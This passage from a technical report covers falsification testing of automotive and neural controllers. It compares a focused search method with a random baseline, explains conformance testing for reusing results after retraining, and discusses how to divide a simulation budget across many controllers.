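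They distinguish safety requirements, which no simulation should violate, from activation requirements, which at least one simulation should satisfy. For example, if the speed limit is 120, the activation requirement might be that the car exceeds 100 at some point. If the car never exceeds 100 in any test, the absence of violations is weak evidence that the limit works. Activation requirements also guard against empty passes, where an "if ... then" requirement holds only because its "if" condition is never met.

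The method has three phases and checks all remaining requirements on every simulation.

It begins with corners of the input space, first trying those that keep each signal at one extreme throughout the run. With only throttle and brake, there are four such inputs, including the one that violates AT1, full throttle with no braking. The phase ends early if several corners in a row reveal nothing new.

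The second phase measures which input numbers affect which requirements. Starting from a random input, the tool changes one number at a time and records

(new score − old score) / size of the change

With ten numbers, one pass takes 11 simulations, and the tool makes 90 passes. When the tool optimises for a requirement, it leaves out any number whose average effect on that requirement is close to zero. This can be a mistake, because a number's effect may also average zero if the number raises the score in half the input space and lowers it in the other half. The tool therefore still varies the omitted numbers at random.

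In the third phase, the tool rescales the scores to make them comparable across requirements. It then focuses on one requirement at a time, usually the one with the lowest score so far. If it doesn't find a violation within the allotted simulations, it moves on to another.

Lidén Eddeland and colleagues compared the focused method with a simple baseline that tries corners and then samples at random. Each had a total of 3,000 simulations to cover all the requirements. The tests used the transmission model, with an easier and a harder set of limits. A second version of the model had 11 artificial signals that appear in the requirements but do not affect the car. The table gives averages over ten runs, with the baseline's result first and the focused method's second. The last column also counts activation requirements.

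| Model and limits | Safety requirements violated | Simulations per success |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, easier | 14.9; 15.5 of 16 | 137; 262 |
| Standard, harder | 12.8; 13.1 of 16 | 187; 267 |
| Artificial signals, easier | 23.9; 23.9 of 32 | 479; 623 |
| Artificial signals, harder | 18.3; 19.3 of 32 | 378; 733 |

The focused method found slightly more violations in three of the four cases but took longer, mainly because it used about 1,000 simulations to measure effects. Over 40 runs, it focused on 243 requirements and violated 51 of them while focusing on them. It violated another 24 at other times. A low score was therefore a poor predictor of which requirement would be violated next.

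Both methods save time by not testing each requirement separately. The standard model has 35 requirements, so separate searches with 3,000 simulations each would take up to 105,000 simulations. At one minute per simulation, that is up to 73 days, compared with about two days for a shared search.

Checking the requirements also takes time. For a set of 17 specifications modelled on Volvo's, Lidén Eddeland reports average checking times of 0.027 to 2.6 seconds per specification. If a model simulates in a fraction of a second, the checks could take longer than the simulation.

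The corner phase is as easy to run on a retrained controller as on the first one, because it uses no knowledge of the controller. However, the effects measured on the first controller may not apply to the retrained one. In this experiment, most inputs had no effect on most requirements because the artificial signals were deliberately not connected to the car. A neural controller that reads every sensor could make each requirement depend a little on every input, and retraining could change those effects. But if the same inputs are irrelevant for both controllers, reusing the measurements would save a third of the second controller's budget.

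### Carrying results over to a retrained controller

The quickest way to reuse old results is to replay old counterexamples, which are inputs that violated requirements on earlier controllers. Running five of them on 20 new controllers takes 100 simulations, or about 17 minutes at 10 seconds each. This shows which known faults remain, but it cannot show that a new controller has no new faults.

Engineers should compare results test by test, because the failure rate can stay the same even when individual results change. For example, retraining might fix ten failures and cause ten others. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a related problem in tests of learned world models, networks that predict how a scene will develop. Comparing individual outcomes between two versions of the test software revealed 43 regressions that a check for changes in the most common verdict had missed. These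 regressions appeared when the test software changed, so an engineer who changes the controller and the test set-up at the same time may not know which one caused a new failure.

Reusing a finding of no violations is harder because it requires evidence that the old and new systems behave alike. Researchers call this similarity conformance, and *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2014) defines it as a measurable closeness between two systems' outputs. A falsification tool can then search for an input on which the outputs differ by more than a chosen amount.

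If the new controller's outputs always stay within ε of the old one's for every permitted input, the score of a simple requirement such as AT1 can fall by at most ε, because taking a minimum or maximum cannot enlarge the difference. For example, if the old cruise controller always kept at least 4 metres more than the safe distance, and retraining changes this margin by at most 1.5 metres, the new controller always keeps at least 2.5 metres more.

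An engineer can find the smallest suitable ε by repeated halving, because systems that stay within 1 metre of each other also stay within 2. If the range starts at 0 to 16 metres, four searches narrow it to a width of 1 metre. The engineer can then reuse this one comparison of the outputs for every requirement on them.

But this argument depends on the largest difference between the controllers and the old controller's lowest score, and falsification can't prove that it has found either. If a search misses one of them, the old controller's result may not transfer to the new one.

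Conformance also fails when retraining changes behaviour by more than the safety margin. In Song and colleagues' lane-keeping experiment, one neural controller never failed but the other three did, so a clean result for the first could not have been applied to the others. Conformance is more promising after light fine-tuning, or when the same controller is used in a slightly heavier car.

*Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) extends the idea to systems with random noise, where two runs with the same input can differ. Its statistical test can also compare one system under two sets of conditions, so it is relevant to product variants.

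### Dividing the budget

The competition's ten trials measure how reliably a tool works. An engineer who wants to know whether a controller is faulty can stop after the first confirmed counterexample, and might choose three trials for the remaining controllers. Applying the savings one after another to the 174-day example gives these upper limits:

| Test plan | Simulations | Time |
|---|---|---|
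| Every requirement separately, ten trials | 1,500,000 | 174 days |
| All five requirements on each simulation | 300,000 | 35 days |
| Three trials instead of ten | 90,000 | 10 days |
| The same work on 20 machines | 90,000 | 12.5 hours |

The methods in the second and third rows save time by searching less, so they can increase misses. Adding machines shortens the wait without reducing the search, although the total computing time stays the same.

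Separate trials are easy to run in parallel because they don't depend on one another's results. A single trial is harder to divide. Random sampling can run all its simulations at once, but ConBO-LS can do so only for its first 100 because it uses the latest scores to choose each later input. GLLMPro can run up to eight simulations at once because its language model proposes up to eight inputs at a time. Running several simulations on one computer can change the results if the simulator is sensitive to the computer's load, as CARLA is.

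The engineer can save more by moving simulations from controllers that have already failed to those that haven't. Suppose one controller fails on 1% of random inputs and another on 0.1%, and there are 1,000 simulations to divide between them. An equal split would miss the rarer fault 61% of the time. Testing the first controller until it fails takes about 100 simulations on average, which leaves about 900 for the second and cuts the chance of missing its fault to 41%. The engineer doesn't know in advance which controller has the more common fault, but can get much of the same benefit by alternating between them and dropping whichever fails first.

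With 20 controllers, a first pass could simulate each one 100 times and check all the requirements on every run. This would take less than six hours in the example. Later passes would concentrate on the controllers that have not yet failed.

Scores can help decide which controllers and configurations to test first. They are easier to compare across controllers than across requirements because the units are the same. If one cruise controller came within 0.2 metres of breaking the safe distance and another within 5 metres, it makes sense to search the first one further. But the engineer should keep testing the second, since an abrupt fault in a small region may not affect nearby scores.

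Stopping a search because it has found nothing is riskier than stopping it after a violation. CRLFal's limit of 100 simulations suits it because it usually finds a violation within 50. The same limit would have cut off at least half of ForeSee's successful trials on the neural magnet requirement NNβ, where its median was 1,066 simulations. A stopping rule therefore has to be based on the tool's record on similar controllers, and retraining may make that record out of date.

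### Evidence from dozens of neural controllers

Song and colleagues' comparison of 32 controllers comes closest to this scale, with at most 1.15 million simulations in total. However, they tested every controller from scratch against one safety requirement, so the study shows that testing dozens of controllers is feasible but not how much of the work could be shared between controllers.

The published tests of ConBO-LS, FalCAuN and the focused method vary the requirements but keep the controller fixed. They support sharing work across requirements, but they don't show whether anything learned from testing one neural controller helps in testing another.

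To measure whether old counterexamples save work on new versions of a controller, researchers could train one controller with 20 different seeds and adjust the thresholds so that all versions fail equally often on random inputs. One search would start from scratch on each version, and another would first replay the counterexamples from earlier versions. If replaying found violations no more often than the same number of random inputs, the versions would share too few faults for old counterexamples to save work. The researchers should then repeat the test with fine-tuned versions of a single network, whose faults are more likely to overlap.
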